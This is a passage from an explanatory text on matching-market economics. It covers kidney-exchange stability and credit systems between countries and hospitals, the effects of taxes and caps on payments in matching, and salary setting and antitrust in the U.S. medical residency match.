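The Living Donor Protection Act would remove insurance and medical-leave barriers for donors without paying them for a kidney. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in early December 2026, according to the PKD Foundation (2026), but the House must also pass it. Another bill, the Living Organ Donor Tax Credit Act, would offer a credit of up to $5,000. Donors would have to report their expenses to claim it, according to the Niskanen Center's *Saving lives and money by incentivizing living organ donation*.

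The *End Kidney Deaths Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, goes further. It would give people who donate to a stranger a tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years, whatever their expenses, and declare that the credit is not valuable consideration. The credit is refundable, so donors who owe less than $10,000 in tax would receive the difference in cash. It would apply to donations from 2027 to 2036. The tracking site PolicyRisk lists the bill only as introduced. If it has not become law when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and sponsors would have to introduce it again.

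Supporters argue that goodwill alone has not met the need. *The End Kidney Deaths Act*, in Works in Progress, reports that living donations have stayed at around 6,000 a year for 25 years. *One minute ask*, an appeal by a campaigner for the bill, cites 447 donations to strangers in 2023, compared with 9,000 deaths on the waiting list. Donations to strangers would have to increase about twentyfold to match the number of deaths, although one such donor can start a chain that helps several patients.

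The full credit costs about as much as six months of dialysis. Paying it to 447 people who would have donated anyway would cost about $22 million for each year's donors. The public saving therefore depends on how many new donors the credit attracts.

The bill would not pay donors in a kidney exchange. To qualify, a donor must not know who will receive any organ in connection with the donation, and a donor in an exchange knows that their own patient will receive one. Patients would pay nothing, so they could not outbid each other, and allocation among them would remain an NTU problem.

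The additional donors could still make exchange easier. In a chain started by a stranger, each pair can receive a kidney before giving one, so the operations do not all have to happen at once. More donors might also help restore stability, but *Core-Stable Kidney Exchange via Altruistic Donors* (2026) shows that when organisations are the players, the number of donors needed can grow in proportion to the size of the pool.

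| Change | Who would pay | Effect on the NTU analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Living Donor Protection Act or Living Organ Donor Tax Credit Act | Nobody pays for the kidney, though the second bill would offset expenses | All of it still applies, possibly with more donors |
| End Kidney Deaths Act | The government pays donors a fixed amount | Limits on cycle length matter less if more chains start, but priority still decides who gets a kidney |
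| Payments within exchanges | Patients pay each other | The permutation game replaces top trading cycles if cycles can have any length |
| Iran's system | The government and the patient pay the donor | Patients who can pay have little need for exchange |
| A market with public purchase | An insurer or the government pays the market price | Exchange matters less, and priority matters only while kidneys are scarce |
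| A market with private purchase | Patients pay the market price | Price replaces priority and exchange, except for patients who cannot pay |

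## Sharing kidney transplants among countries and hospitals

Countries or hospitals often decide which patient-donor pairs enter a kidney exchange, and each wants transplants for its own patients. Researchers have modelled this both as a TU game, where countries divide a total number of transplants, and as an NTU game, where each country has only the transplants its own patients receive.

Countries gain by pooling their patient-donor pairs because a larger pool contains more compatible exchanges. *Complexity and Manipulation of International Kidney Exchange Programmes with Country-Specific Parameters* (Colley, Manlove and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to pool them. The Nordic countries in the Scandiatransplant programme use a merged pool, which replaces their national programmes. Italy, Portugal and Spain use a consecutive pool, where each country first arranges as many transplants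 as it can at home and then shares only the pairs left over. A consecutive pool never gives a country fewer transplants than it could arrange alone, but the countries have usually matched the easiest pairs at home before they combine the rest.

### Three countries with one pair each

In a partitioned matching game, each country has a set of patient-donor pairs, and each exchange involves only two pairs. The simplest version treats all compatible kidneys as equally good. In the TU game, v(S) is the largest number of transplants that the countries in S can arrange among their own pairs. In the NTU game, a country's payoff is the number of its own patients who get a kidney.

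Suppose countries A, B and C have one pair each, and any two of the pairs can swap. Only one swap can take place, so two patients get kidneys and the third does not. The table tests the outcome in which A and B swap.

| Test | What stability requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TU core | Every two countries have at least 2 between them | Impossible, because the three would need 3 and there are only 2 transplants |
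| NTU weak core | No two countries could both gain | Stable, because A and B cannot have more than one transplant each |
| NTU strong core | No two countries could arrange for one to gain and the other not to lose | Unstable, because C gains by swapping with A, and A loses nothing |

The same is true of the other two swaps, so the TU core and the strong core are empty, but the weak core contains all three swaps. If utility were transferable, the countries could keep outbidding one another, as the roommates do when they can pay each other.

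The weak core outcome depends on A staying with B out of indifference, so even a small benefit from C, such as covering A's transport costs, would upset it. Doubling the numbers solves the problem, as it did with the roommates. If each country has two such pairs, three swaps treat all six patients, and the payoffs (2, 2, 2) pass all three tests.

### Testing for a TU core

With one pair per country, a modeller can test whether a division is in the TU core by checking only single countries and coalitions of two. With two pairs each, larger coalitions matter too, because country 1 can swap with country 2, which can use its other pair to swap with country 3, and so on. These swaps can form only chains and rings, which a computer can search quickly. With three pairs each, the chains can branch.

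With at most two patient-donor pairs per country, fast methods can find a core division or show that none exists. Benedek and colleagues prove that with three pairs, checking whether a given division is in the core is co-NP-complete, and deciding whether the core is empty is co-NP-hard. They prove the second result by building games whose core is empty exactly when a network contains a group of points that each have three links to others in the group, except for one point with two. Nobody knows a fast way to find such a group in every network.

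This matters more for hospitals than for countries. Most international programmes have three to eight members, so a computer can check every coalition, which would be impractical with fifty hospitals.

### Taking turns through credits

A TU division may also require fractions of a transplant. In the three-country example, the symmetrical division is ⅔ each, which is impossible in a single round. But European programmes typically run a new round every three months, so countries can take turns. Klimentova and colleagues proposed a credit system for this in 2021, and Benedek, Biró and colleagues (2021), in *Computing Balanced Solutions for Large International Kidney Exchange Schemes*, tested it on a larger scale. Each round works as follows:

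1. Calculate each country's fair share of the transplants, using a rule for dividing gains in TU games such as the Shapley value.
2. Add the country's credit from earlier rounds to get its target.
3. Among all the sets of swaps that give the most transplants, choose the one closest to the targets.
4. Subtract the number of transplants each country received from its target, and carry the difference forward as its new credit.

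Suppose A, B and C each enter one new pair in every round, and any two pairs can always swap.

| Round | Credit brought forward (A, B, C) | Fair share | Target | Transplants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | ⅔ each | ⅔, ⅔, ⅔ | 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | −⅓, −⅓, ⅔ | ⅔ each | ⅓, ⅓, 1⅓ | 1, 0, 1 |
| 3 | −⅔, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅔ each | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |

After three rounds, each country has had two transplants and all credits are back to zero. Each country has therefore received its ⅔ of a transplant per round on average.

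Benedek and colleagues give a two-round example with unequal countries. In round 1, four pairs stand in a line and can swap only with their neighbours. The first pair belongs to country 1, the middle two to country 2 and the last to country 3. Country 2 could treat both its patients by itself, but if it swaps with countries 1 and 3 instead, all four patients get kidneys. In round 2, each country has one pair. Country 1's pair can swap with either of the other two, but those two cannot swap with each other.

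| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: fair share and target | ⅔ | 2⅔ | ⅔ |
| Round 1: transplants | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Credit carried forward | −⅓ | ⅔ | −⅓ |
| Round 2: fair share | 1⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Round 2: target | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Round 2: transplants | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Credit carried forward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In round 2, the programme could have given the second transplant to country 2 or country 3. It chose country 2 because of the credit that country had earned in round 1, when it helped two foreign patients without gaining any transplants for itself.

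In round 2 of the example, country 1's fair share is 1⅓ transplants, but it has only one patient. If every later round were the same, its credit would grow by ⅓ each time. Under the nucleolus, another rule for dividing gains, its fair share would be 2, and its credit would grow by a whole transplant each round. The resulting payoffs, (2, 0, 0), are the only ones in the TU core. The TU model treats transplants like money, which a country can always use more of, so it can give a country a claim to more kidneys than it has patients. The country can use that extra claim only if it later has enough patients.

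### What the simulations found

Benedek and colleagues did not find credits building up in this way in their simulations. They generated 100 pools of about 2,000 pairs and split each pool among four to fifteen countries. Each simulation ran for 24 quarterly rounds, with new pairs arriving over time and patients leaving if unmatched after a year. To measure imbalance, the researchers added up the gaps between countries' targets and their actual transplants, then divided by the total number of transplants.

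With fifteen countries of different sizes and fair shares based on the nucleolus, the imbalance was 2.45% when the programme minimised only the largest gap between a country's target and its transplants. It fell to 1.13% when the programme also minimised the second-largest gap, then the third, and so on. The paper's finding that programmes can be up to 54% more balanced comes from this comparison. Both methods used credits, so the 54% does not measure the effect of credits. Ignoring targets and choosing any largest set of swaps produced an imbalance of more than 8%, so most of the improvement came from having targets at all. None of these choices noticeably changed the total number of transplants.

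The Shapley value and the similar Banzhaf value gave the best results, with an imbalance of about 0.5%. The differences between rules were small enough that policymakers could choose one for other reasons. Benedek and colleagues report that in an earlier set of simulations, almost all the fair shares and actual outcomes were in the TU core, so the core may rarely be empty when countries have many pairs.

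These simulations assume that every country submits all its pairs and never leaves. They show that credits can keep a programme balanced if countries cooperate, but not that credits would persuade them to cooperate.

Benedek, Biró and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computing balanced solutions for large international kidney exchange schemes when cycle length is unbounded* that the TU core is never empty when cycles can be of any length. Their proof uses the permutation game between individual pairs, whose core is also never empty, and gives each country the sum of its pairs' payoffs in a core outcome of that game. If a group of countries could do better by leaving, their pairs could do better by leaving too, which a core outcome rules out.

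In simulations with up to ten countries, unlimited cycles produced 46% more transplants on average than swaps alone, and the imbalance stayed below 2% under every rule. But some cycles were very long, especially in the first round, and all the operations in a cycle normally take place at the same time. Finding the outcome closest to the targets, which is step 3 of the credit system, is quick with swaps alone but NP-hard when cycles can have any length.

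### When transplants stay where they are

Csáji and colleagues argue that an NTU game is a more natural model, because what matters to a country is how many of its own patients get a kidney. They prove that if no country has more than two pairs, the weak core is never empty. Their method for finding a stable outcome has two stages:

1. Look for a ring of countries in which each country uses one pair to swap with the country before it and its other pair to swap with the country after it. Carry out these swaps, which give every country in the ring two transplants, then remove those countries and look for another ring. A country whose own two pairs can swap with each other counts as a ring by itself.
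2. When no rings are left, choose a set of swaps that treats as many patients as possible, including all those from stage 1.

No coalition can block the result. Countries with two transplants cannot gain, and the others cannot form a ring, so a blocking coalition would have to be a chain of countries with fewer than two. The country at each end of a chain gets one transplant and those in between get two. For all of them to gain, the end countries must have had none before, and those in between at most one. A chain of four countries, for instance, would contain three swaps and break up at most two. The chain would therefore increase the total number of transplants, which is impossible because stage 2 already maximized it.

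With more pairs per country, the weak core can be empty. Csáji and colleagues give an example from Zsuzsanna Jankó with three countries and seven pairs each. The pairs belong to five groups, and two pairs can swap if and only if they are in the same group.

| Group | Pairs from A | Pairs from B | Pairs from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
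| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each group has an odd number of pairs, so at least one patient in each gets no kidney, and at most 16 of the 21 patients can get one. A country can treat four of its patients alone, so it would leave if fewer than four of them got kidneys. Any two countries can treat twelve patients together, split 5–7, 6–6 or 7–5.

When all three countries cooperate, the two with the fewest transplants have at most ten between them. If they have five each, they can leave together and get six each. If they have four and six, they can leave and get five and seven. Smaller totals are even easier to improve on, so no outcome is stable. Making utility transferable would not change this, because every two countries would need at least 12 transplants between them to stay. All three would then need at least 18, which is more than they get by cooperating.

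Requiring stability never reduces the number of transplants if exchanges are limited to swaps. A programme can always enlarge a set of swaps to the maximum size without dropping any patient it already treats. Enlarging a stable outcome this way leaves no country with fewer transplants, so the outcome remains stable. If the weak or strong core is non-empty, it therefore contains an outcome with the most transplants possible.

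Examples like Jankó's also seem to be very unusual. Csáji and colleagues cite a master's thesis by Collette, who simulated international programmes and always found an outcome in the weak core. *Core-Stable Kidney Exchange via Altruistic Donors* reports similar results when the players are organisations. In 1,439 of 1,440 simulated markets, at least one outcome with the most transplants was in the weak core.

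A programme may choose an unstable outcome even when a stable one exists. The same paper's simulations used a typical set of priorities, which puts the number of transplants first, followed by criteria such as shorter cycles and hard-to-match patients. In some settings, organisations could block the chosen outcome in up to 35% of markets. A programme should therefore test whether the outcome it plans to carry out is stable.

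### Are credits a form of side payment?

Colley and colleagues give an example in which credits could make one more transplant possible. Country H has two pairs that can swap with each other. Country J has two pairs that cannot, but they can form a three-way cycle with one of H's pairs.

| | H's transplants | J's transplants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H swaps at home | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Three-way cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 |
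| Three-way cycle, and J repays one transplant later | 1 now, 1 later | 2 now, 1 fewer later | 3 now |

A merged pool that maximises transplants would choose the three-way cycle, but H does better by leaving. Without credits, the home swap is the only stable outcome, so when three-way exchanges are possible, requiring stability reduces the total by one transplant. In the TU game, the countries can divide the three transplants in any way that gives H at least 2, so they can choose the three-way cycle if J owes H at least one transplant.

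The credit works like a side payment but differs from money in three ways. First, its value depends on future patients. J can honor the credit only if a later round offers a choice between helping H's patients and helping J's. H must also value a later transplant as much as one now, even though some of its patients may die or become too ill for surgery while waiting.

Second, one of H's patients goes without a kidney so that another of them can have one later. A health ministry that counts transplants may regard this as an even trade, but the first patient would not. The TU model is therefore easier to defend when the players are countries than when they are patients.

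Third, countries have to trust each other to make up any imbalance later. After the three-way cycle, J is one transplant ahead and could leave before making up the difference. It has reason to stay only if it expects to gain more from future rounds than it owes. Benedek and colleagues' simulations suggest that the gain from staying depends on the size of the countries. When they divided 2,000 pairs equally among four countries, pooling raised the total number of transplants by about 9%. When they divided the same pairs among fifteen, pooling nearly tripled the total. A small country would therefore lose much more by leaving than a large one, and a credit system that includes a few large countries may need a binding agreement.

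Donors who offer a kidney to a stranger can help without needing anything in return. In the three-country example, suppose such a donor registers with the joint programme and gives a kidney to the patient left out of the swap. Each country then has one transplant. If two countries left, they would still have only two transplants between them, because they could not take the donor with them. The outcome is therefore in the TU core as well as the strong core.

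*Core-Stable Kidney Exchange via Altruistic Donors* proposes keeping some of these donors in reserve for this purpose. In the simulations with typical priorities, a programme never needed more than three extra donors to make its outcome stable in the weak sense. In a standard model where compatibility is random, the number needed grows with the logarithm of the pool's size, much more slowly than in the worst case. Unlike credits, these donors solve the problem within a single round, so a programme could use both.

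### Hospitals that withhold easy pairs

In the United States, transplant hospitals operate independently, and three national exchange programmes compete for their patient-donor pairs. Hospitals often match their easiest pairs internally and register only the hard ones. This makes the national pools less useful, because hard-to-match patients need the easy pairs.

A stable outcome does not prevent this. Suppose seven pairs stand in a line, and each can swap only with its neighbours. Hospital A owns the first, fourth, fifth and sixth pairs, and hospital B owns the second, third and seventh:

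A – B – B – A – A – A – B

At most three swaps are possible, so one patient doesn't get a kidney. If that patient is from hospital A, only three of A's four patients get transplants. But A could withhold the fifth and sixth pairs and arrange a swap between them itself. The programme would then match the first pair with the second and the third with the fourth, so all four of A's patients would get kidneys. If the patient who misses out is from hospital B, B can get kidneys for all its patients by withholding the second and third pairs in the same way. So under any rule that always maximises the number of transplants, at least one hospital can gain by withholding pairs.

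Yet every outcome with three swaps is in the weak core, because neither hospital could treat more than two patients on its own and together they cannot treat all seven. The core tests whether a hospital would gain by leaving with all its pairs, but a hospital can withhold only its easy pairs and register the rest. A non-empty core, with or without transferable utility, therefore does not show that hospitals will register all their pairs.

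Csáji and colleagues cite a proof by Ashlagi and Roth that if a rule gives hospitals no reason to withhold patient-donor pairs and never leaves a hospital worse off than it would be alone, it cannot guarantee more than half the maximum number of transplants. This holds even when exchanges are limited to swaps between two pairs. It is a worst-case result, but it is one reason Csáji and colleagues study the core instead.

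Another approach is to reward hospitals for what they contribute. The National Kidney Registry, the largest of the three American programmes, gives hospitals positive credits for registering easy-to-match pairs and negative credits for hard-to-match ones. Credits between countries instead depend on how many transplants each country receives. The survey *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025) points out that the hospital credits are meant to get hospitals to disclose their pairs, while the country credits rest on the assumption that countries do not act strategically.

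Countries may also have strategic reasons to hold back. In the earlier example with a three-way cycle, country H could claim it lacks the capacity for international transplants. A merged pool would then have to choose H's home swap, which gives H two transplants instead of one. Colley and colleagues designed a rule that removes the incentive to misstate such limits. It arranges national exchanges first, then considers international cycles in random order. In simulations, it produced 84% more transplants than separate national programmes, but 28% fewer than a merged pool in which every country reported its limits truthfully.

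## Modelling payments that are taxed, capped or confined to some players

Transplant credits transfer value between countries imperfectly, and many ordinary payments are imperfect transfers too. Income tax takes part of a wage, a salary cap limits what a firm can offer, and competition law may let buyers share costs but forbid sellers to do so. TU and NTU are the two extremes, and the modeller needs to know where between them the prediction changes.

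### One frontier for each pair

Utility is imperfectly transferable when partners can pay each other but the payer's loss differs from the recipient's gain. The modeller describes each possible pair by its frontier, the most that one partner can get for each payoff to the other. Suppose a worker values a job at *a* before pay, and the firm values the worker at *g*.

| Payments | Most the firm can have if the worker gets u | Shape of the frontier |
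|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted (TU) | a + g − u | Straight line with slope −1 |
| Taxed at rate t | g − (u − a)/(1 − t) if u is above a, g + (1 − t)(a − u) if u is below a | Two straight lines that meet at (a, g) |
| Wages capped at c | a + g − u, for u up to a + c | Straight line that stops |
| Banned (NTU) | g, for u up to a | Single corner at (a, g) |

As the tax rises from 0 to 100%, the two lines in the second row fold inwards from the straight line to the corner. Jaffe and Kominers (2013) use this in *Taxation in Matching Markets* to link the assignment game (no tax) to Gale and Shapley's model (100% tax).

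An outcome is again stable if no pair or single person could do better, but each pair can now choose any point on its joint frontier. Galichon, Kominers and Weber, in *Costly Concessions* (2019), express this with one number, D, for each pair. If the worker currently gets u and the firm gets v, D is the amount each would have to give up to land on their joint frontier. A negative D means that both could gain by pairing up. In a stable outcome, D is 0 for partners and at least 0 for every other pair. With TU, D is (u + v − a − g)/2, and with NTU it is the larger of u − a and v − g. The same test covers taxes, wasted effort and aversion to risk. *Costly Concessions* also proves that, under minimal assumptions, an equilibrium exists and is unique in large markets where tastes vary from person to person.

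According to the survey *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026), if a substitutes condition holds, economists can use these pairwise conditions to prove existence, predict how a market responds to change, and design algorithms, even without a total surplus to maximise.

### Where a tax changes the match

Suppose a worker can take a job at firm A or firm B. Before pay, the job at A is worth 0 to the worker and the job at B is worth 2. Firm A values the worker at 5 and firm B at 1, so the match with A produces 5 in total and the match with B produces 3. If a tax takes a share t of any wage, A's best offer is worth 5(1 − t) to the worker and B's best offer is worth 2 + (1 − t). Firm A wins as long as

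5(1 − t) ≥ 2 + (1 − t)

which holds up to a tax of 50%. A tax of 40% changes what the worker takes home but not where they work, so a TU model would still predict the match. At 60%, the worker goes to B, as they would if wages were banned. Other limits on pay have their own switching points:

| Limit on pay | A's best offer to the worker | B's best offer | A hires the worker if |
|---|---|---|---|
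| None | 5 | 3 | Always |
| Tax at rate t | 5(1 − t) | 2 + (1 − t) | t is at most 50% |
| Fixed fee f on any wage | 5 − f | 3 − f, or 2 with no wage | f is at most 3 |
| Cap of c | c, up to 5 | 2 + c, up to 3 | c is at least 3 |
| No wages allowed | 0 | 2 | Never |

Two restrictions can also offset each other. With a tax of 60%, a minimum wage of 1.5 would stop B from hiring, because the worker is worth only 1 to it. The worker would then go to A, and the total would rise from 3 to 5. But the worker would not benefit, because they would have had at least 2 at B, and A can offer at most 2 after tax.

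### Weighting one side more heavily

Dupuy, Galichon and colleagues (2020), in *Taxation in Matching Markets*, a later version of Jaffe and Kominers's paper, generalise the calculation. They define a wage market as one where no worker would take a job without pay. With a proportional tax, every stable matching in a wage market maximises

total value to firms + (total value to workers)/(1 − t)

where both values are before pay. Dividing a worker's utility by 1 − t converts it into pre-tax money, and in those units a wage is worth as much to the worker as it costs the firm. The market therefore becomes a TU game after rescaling, as Ana and Ben's choice of flat did. In the example, A scores 5 and B scores 1 + 2/(1 − t), and the two are equal at 50%. (Subtracting 2 from the worker's value for each job would make this a wage market without changing which firm wins.)

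A higher tax increases the weight on workers' values, so it moves workers towards jobs they like and away from jobs where they are more productive. It can never raise the total value of the match. Suppose raising the tax rate from t moves the market to a matching that workers like more. The market chose the original matching at rate t, so firms must lose at least 1/(1 − t) times what workers gain, and that factor is never below 1. Dupuy and colleagues also prove that every wage market has some tax rate below which only the matchings with the highest total value are stable.

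The same rescaling works if each worker faces a different flat rate, and sometimes when there is no tax. *The Pond Dilemma with Heterogeneous Relative Concerns* (2024) considers co-workers who care about earning more than each other. Suppose two workers share 10. The first cares only about their own pay, while the second also gains half a unit of utility for every unit by which they out-earn the first. Moving one unit of pay from the first to the second lowers the first's utility by 1 and raises the second's by 2. Halving the second worker's utility makes the exchange one for one.

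A tax can lower the total even when people work just as much, though economists usually look for its cost in reduced work. In the example, the worker works the same amount after switching firms, but the total falls by 2. At a tax of 50%, A has to pay its full 5 to compete, and B would pay 1, so taxable pay drops by 4 when the worker switches. The standard estimate of the loss multiplies the tax rate by the fall in taxable pay. This gives the correct answer of 2 because each firm pays the worker their full value to that firm. Dupuy and colleagues find that the estimate fails when firms keep part of the surplus, because a change in wages may then only move profit between firms and workers.

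### When a higher tax improves the match

If payments can flow in both directions, a higher tax sometimes leads to a better match. In an example from Jaffe and Kominers, a firm has one position. An intern would gain 200 from it but is worth nothing to the firm. An ordinary worker is worth 100 to the firm and would take the job for slightly more than 8.

| Tax | Most the firm could receive from the intern | Who gets the position | Total value |
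|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | Intern, who pays the firm | 200 |
| 80% | 40 | Worker, whom the firm pays | 92 |
| 100% | 0 | Intern, who pays nothing | 200 |

At a tax rate of 80%, the firm can pay the worker 50, of which the worker keeps 10, and still keep 50 itself. The intern cannot match that. When the rate is close to 100%, too little of the payment reaches the worker, so the firm takes the intern. The worker gets the position at any rate between 60% and 90%.

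In simulations of small random markets, Dupuy and colleagues found that 55% of the markets had some range of tax rates where a higher tax raised the total. Such ranges were rare at tax rates below 50%, so they matter less for income tax than for transfers that waste most of what the giver spends. For example, a college may offer free housing that costs far more than a student would pay for it.

Progressive taxes, which *An Algorithm for the Assignment Game Beyond Additive Valuations* (2024) gives as a reason for using imperfectly transferable utility in hiring markets, can have the same effect even when only firms pay. Dupuy and colleagues give this example:

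| Possible match | Value to firm | Value to worker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 and worker 1 | 21 | −10 | 11 |
| Firm 1 and worker 2 | 35 | −15 | 20 |
| Firm 2 and worker 2 | 21 | −10 | 11 |

The best outcome, with a total of 22, is for firm 1 to hire worker 1 and firm 2 to hire worker 2. With a flat tax of 50%, firm 1 can attract worker 2 with a wage of 32, which leaves 16 after tax, 1 more than the 15 worker 2 needs to work there. Firm 2 can pay at most 21, which would give worker 2 a gain of only 0.5. Worker 2 therefore joins firm 1, worker 1 and firm 2 are left without partners, and the total is 20. If the tax on pay above 20 rises to 75%, even a wage of 35 from firm 1 leaves worker 2 only 13.75, which is less than the 15 needed. Worker 2 then goes to firm 2, and the total rises to 22.

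A regulator can also change the match on purpose. *Evaluating the Efficiency of Regulation in Matching Markets with Distributional Disparities* (2022) develops a method for choosing taxes and subsidies that bring enough doctors to each region while keeping welfare as high as possible.

### Payments within groups

Some rules limit who may pay whom instead of how much. Grosz and Vanoli (2026), in *Stability in Combinatorial Markets with Side Payments*, study buyers and sellers who trade bundles of indivisible goods through a clearinghouse. They divide the players into groups, and only members of the same group can pay each other on top of the market prices. One group containing everyone gives TU, and a separate group for each player gives NTU. If competition law stops sellers from colluding but lets buyers cooperate, the buyers form one group and each seller forms a separate group.

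A payoff list is in the core for a given set of groups if it meets two conditions:

1. Some trade gives each group the same total as the list does.
2. No coalition can trade by itself so that, in every group it draws on, its members from that group together get more than the list gives them.

In one of their examples, here with desks and lamps as the goods, all desks have the same price, and so do all lamps. Seller 1 can deliver one or two desks for a total of 10. Buyer 1 values a desk at 9 and buyer 2 values one at 4. Selling both desks covers the cost only if the price is at least 5, which is more than buyer 2 would pay. Sellers 2 and 3 have one lamp each and would accept no less than 5 and 1 respectively. Buyer 3 would pay 8 for both lamps and nothing for one, so the price can be at most 4, which is less than seller 2 would accept.

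Without side payments, nobody trades. If buyers can pay each other, buyer 1 can help buyer 2 afford a desk, for a gain of 13 − 10 = 3. If sellers can pay each other, seller 3 can compensate seller 2, for a gain of 8 − 6 = 2.

More freedom to pay can also destroy stability. In another of their examples, sellers 1 and 2 can each supply a chair or a table, but supplying both would cost too much. A chair costs seller 1 $3$ and seller 2 $6$, and a table costs either of them $3$. Buyer 1 wants two chairs, worth $10$ together, and buyer 2 wants a table, worth $5$. If all chairs must sell at the same price, that price must be at least $6$ for both sellers to supply one, so two chairs would cost buyer 1 more than they are worth. The sellers then compete to supply buyer 2, who gets a table for $3$. This outcome is stable, with a total gain of $2$.

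If the sellers can pay each other, they can sell buyer 1 two chairs at slightly less than 5 each and share the proceeds. They prefer this to competing to sell a table, which earns them nothing. But the chairs produce a gain of only 1, so buyer 2 can offer one of the sellers a better deal for a table, and neither arrangement lasts. The same market also has another seller and two more buyers. These buyers are in the same position as the desk buyers, so their trade with that seller can go ahead only if buyers can pay each other. The tabulated figures are based on a gain of 10 from this trade.

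| Who may pay each other | Stable total, desks and lamps | Stable total, chairs and tables |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 2 |
| Buyers only | 3 | 12 |
| Sellers only | 2 | No stable outcome |
| Everyone | 5 | No stable outcome |

In the second market, therefore, a modeller who assumed TU would predict instability, and one who assumed NTU would miss most of the gains.

### Why personalised prices remove the difference

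These results depend on uniform prices, because charging buyers different prices can have the same effect as a side payment between them. If seller 1 charges buyer 1 a price of 7 for a desk and buyer 2 a price of 3, the buyers get the same payoffs as if both paid 5 and buyer 1 gave buyer 2 another 2.

Grosz and Vanoli prove that when every buyer and seller can agree on their own price, the core is the same whichever groups may make side payments. Their proof replaces any side payment in a stable outcome with changes in prices. For example, the payer can give a seller more for a good, that seller can charge another buyer less, and so on until the money reaches the intended recipient.

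If there is no such route, the payer belongs to a set of players that gets no money from outside. These players could stop supplying outsiders, keep the side payment and share it so that each of them gains, so the original outcome was not stable.

Personalised prices make a ban on side payments ineffective. In the market with chairs and tables, buyer 1 could pay one seller 3.5 for a chair and the other 6.2, so no outcome would be stable even under a complete ban. Before deciding how to model side payments, a modeller should check whether prices can differ between people.

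### Salaries in the medical residency match

New American doctors train in hospitals as residents, and nearly all of them get their posts through the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP). Because hospitals set salaries before the match, residents cannot negotiate higher ones.

Bulow and Levin argued in *Matching and Price Competition* (2006) that this system lowers and compresses pay. A two-hospital version of their model shows how. A strong doctor and a weak doctor care only about pay, measured as the amount above a basic salary. Having the strong doctor instead of the weak one is worth 10 to hospital H and 6 to hospital L. If the hospitals could bid for each doctor separately, L would drop out at 6, so H would hire the strong doctor for 6 and the weak one would get 0.

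In the match, each hospital must choose one salary without knowing the other's, and pay it whichever doctor it gets. No fixed pair of salaries is an equilibrium. If H knew what L would pay, it would offer slightly more, and L would then do better to offer 0. In equilibrium, both hospitals therefore choose at random. H is equally likely to offer any salary from 0 to 6. L offers 0 with a probability of 40%, and otherwise chooses in the same way as H.

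| | Separate bids | One salary set in advance (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong doctor's pay | 6 | 3.6 |
| Weak doctor's pay | 0 | 1.2 |
| Total pay | 6 | 4.8 |
| Chance that L gets the strong doctor | 0% | 30% |

Total pay falls by a fifth, and the gap between the doctors shrinks from 6 to 2.4. With only two hospitals, the doctors' loss comes entirely from mismatches. In the larger markets that Bulow and Levin studied, inefficiency is small and most of the doctors' loss becomes hospital profit.

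Kojima replied in 2007 that pay need not be lower if hospitals hire more than one doctor. Suppose H has two posts with the same salary, and there is a second weak doctor. Every increase now costs H twice as much, so H will not go above 5. In equilibrium, H pays each of its doctors about 2.08 on average and L pays 2.5. Total pay averages about 6.67, more than the 6 that separate bids could produce.

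Niederle and Roth (2003) compared pay in medical fellowships, the specialist training that follows residency, between specialties that fill these posts through a match and those that do not. Pay was no lower in specialties with a match, which counts against the claim that a match by itself lowers pay. This is weaker evidence about residency, because hospitals often put fellows and residents on the same pay scale. If the residency match lowered that scale, it could lower pay in fellowships both with and without a match.

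### Flexible salaries and the value of training

Crawford proposed letting the match set salaries, an idea that Echenique and Galichon mention as a reason to study the effects of transfers. Hospitals would rank combinations of doctor and salary, doctors would rank combinations of hospital and salary, and a version of deferred acceptance would choose the pairings and salaries together. In the first two-hospital example, this would restore the result of separate bids. The strong doctor's pay would rise from an average of 3.6 to about 6, so residents would gain as a group even though the weak doctor's pay would fall from 1.2 to about 0.

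Agarwal's *An Empirical Model of the Medical Match* (2015) suggests that flexible salaries might not raise pay much. Agarwal used data on which residents went to which family medicine programmes to estimate how much residents value good training, then simulated a market with negotiable salaries. Residents in the simulation still earned $23,000 to $43,000 less than the value of their work, with the largest gap at the most desirable programmes.

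The reason is that good programmes have few places, and residents will accept lower pay to get one. If training at H were worth 4 more to the strong doctor in the example than training at L, H could outbid L with a salary of 2 instead of 6. Agarwal concluded that this shortage, rather than the design of the match, was the likely cause of low pay. Agarwal's figures come from a simulation of one specialty, so they do not rule out some effect from the match.

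### The antitrust exemption

Residents sued the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) and others in 2002, claiming that the match illegally held down their pay. Congress exempted the match from antitrust law in 2004, which ended the case. The House Judiciary Committee opened a new investigation in March 2025. According to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *House Judiciary Subcommittee Reviews Medical Residency Match Antitrust Exemption*, critics told a hearing in May that the match restricts residents' pay and mobility. Other witnesses warned that ending the current system could make placement disorderly and unfair. NRMP (2025) replied in December that the inquiry rested on "significant misunderstandings".

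The committee's staff published *Medical Mis-Match* (2026) in March, and MLex's *Medical residency program burdens market, US House committee report says* (2026) reports that the committee called on Congress to repeal the exemption. Senator Mike Lee introduced a repeal bill on April 16, and Representative Victoria Spartz introduced one in the House. The senator's announcement, *Lee Introduces Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act* (2026), puts first-year pay at about $66,712 in 2024 and calls it far below that of comparable professionals. Congress does not appear to have voted on either bill, and both will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes them. Roth's *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency* (2026) describes two other lawsuits, which concern the systems students use to apply rather than the match.

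Repeal would let residents sue but leave the match in place. Unless a court or a settlement made salaries negotiable, a modeller could still use an NTU model to predict which hospital each resident joins, but would need a separate model of how hospitals set salaries.

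## Choosing how to divide the gains

The core often contains many divisions, or none. A court splitting the cost of a runway needs exactly one division, as does a kidney programme setting each country's target.

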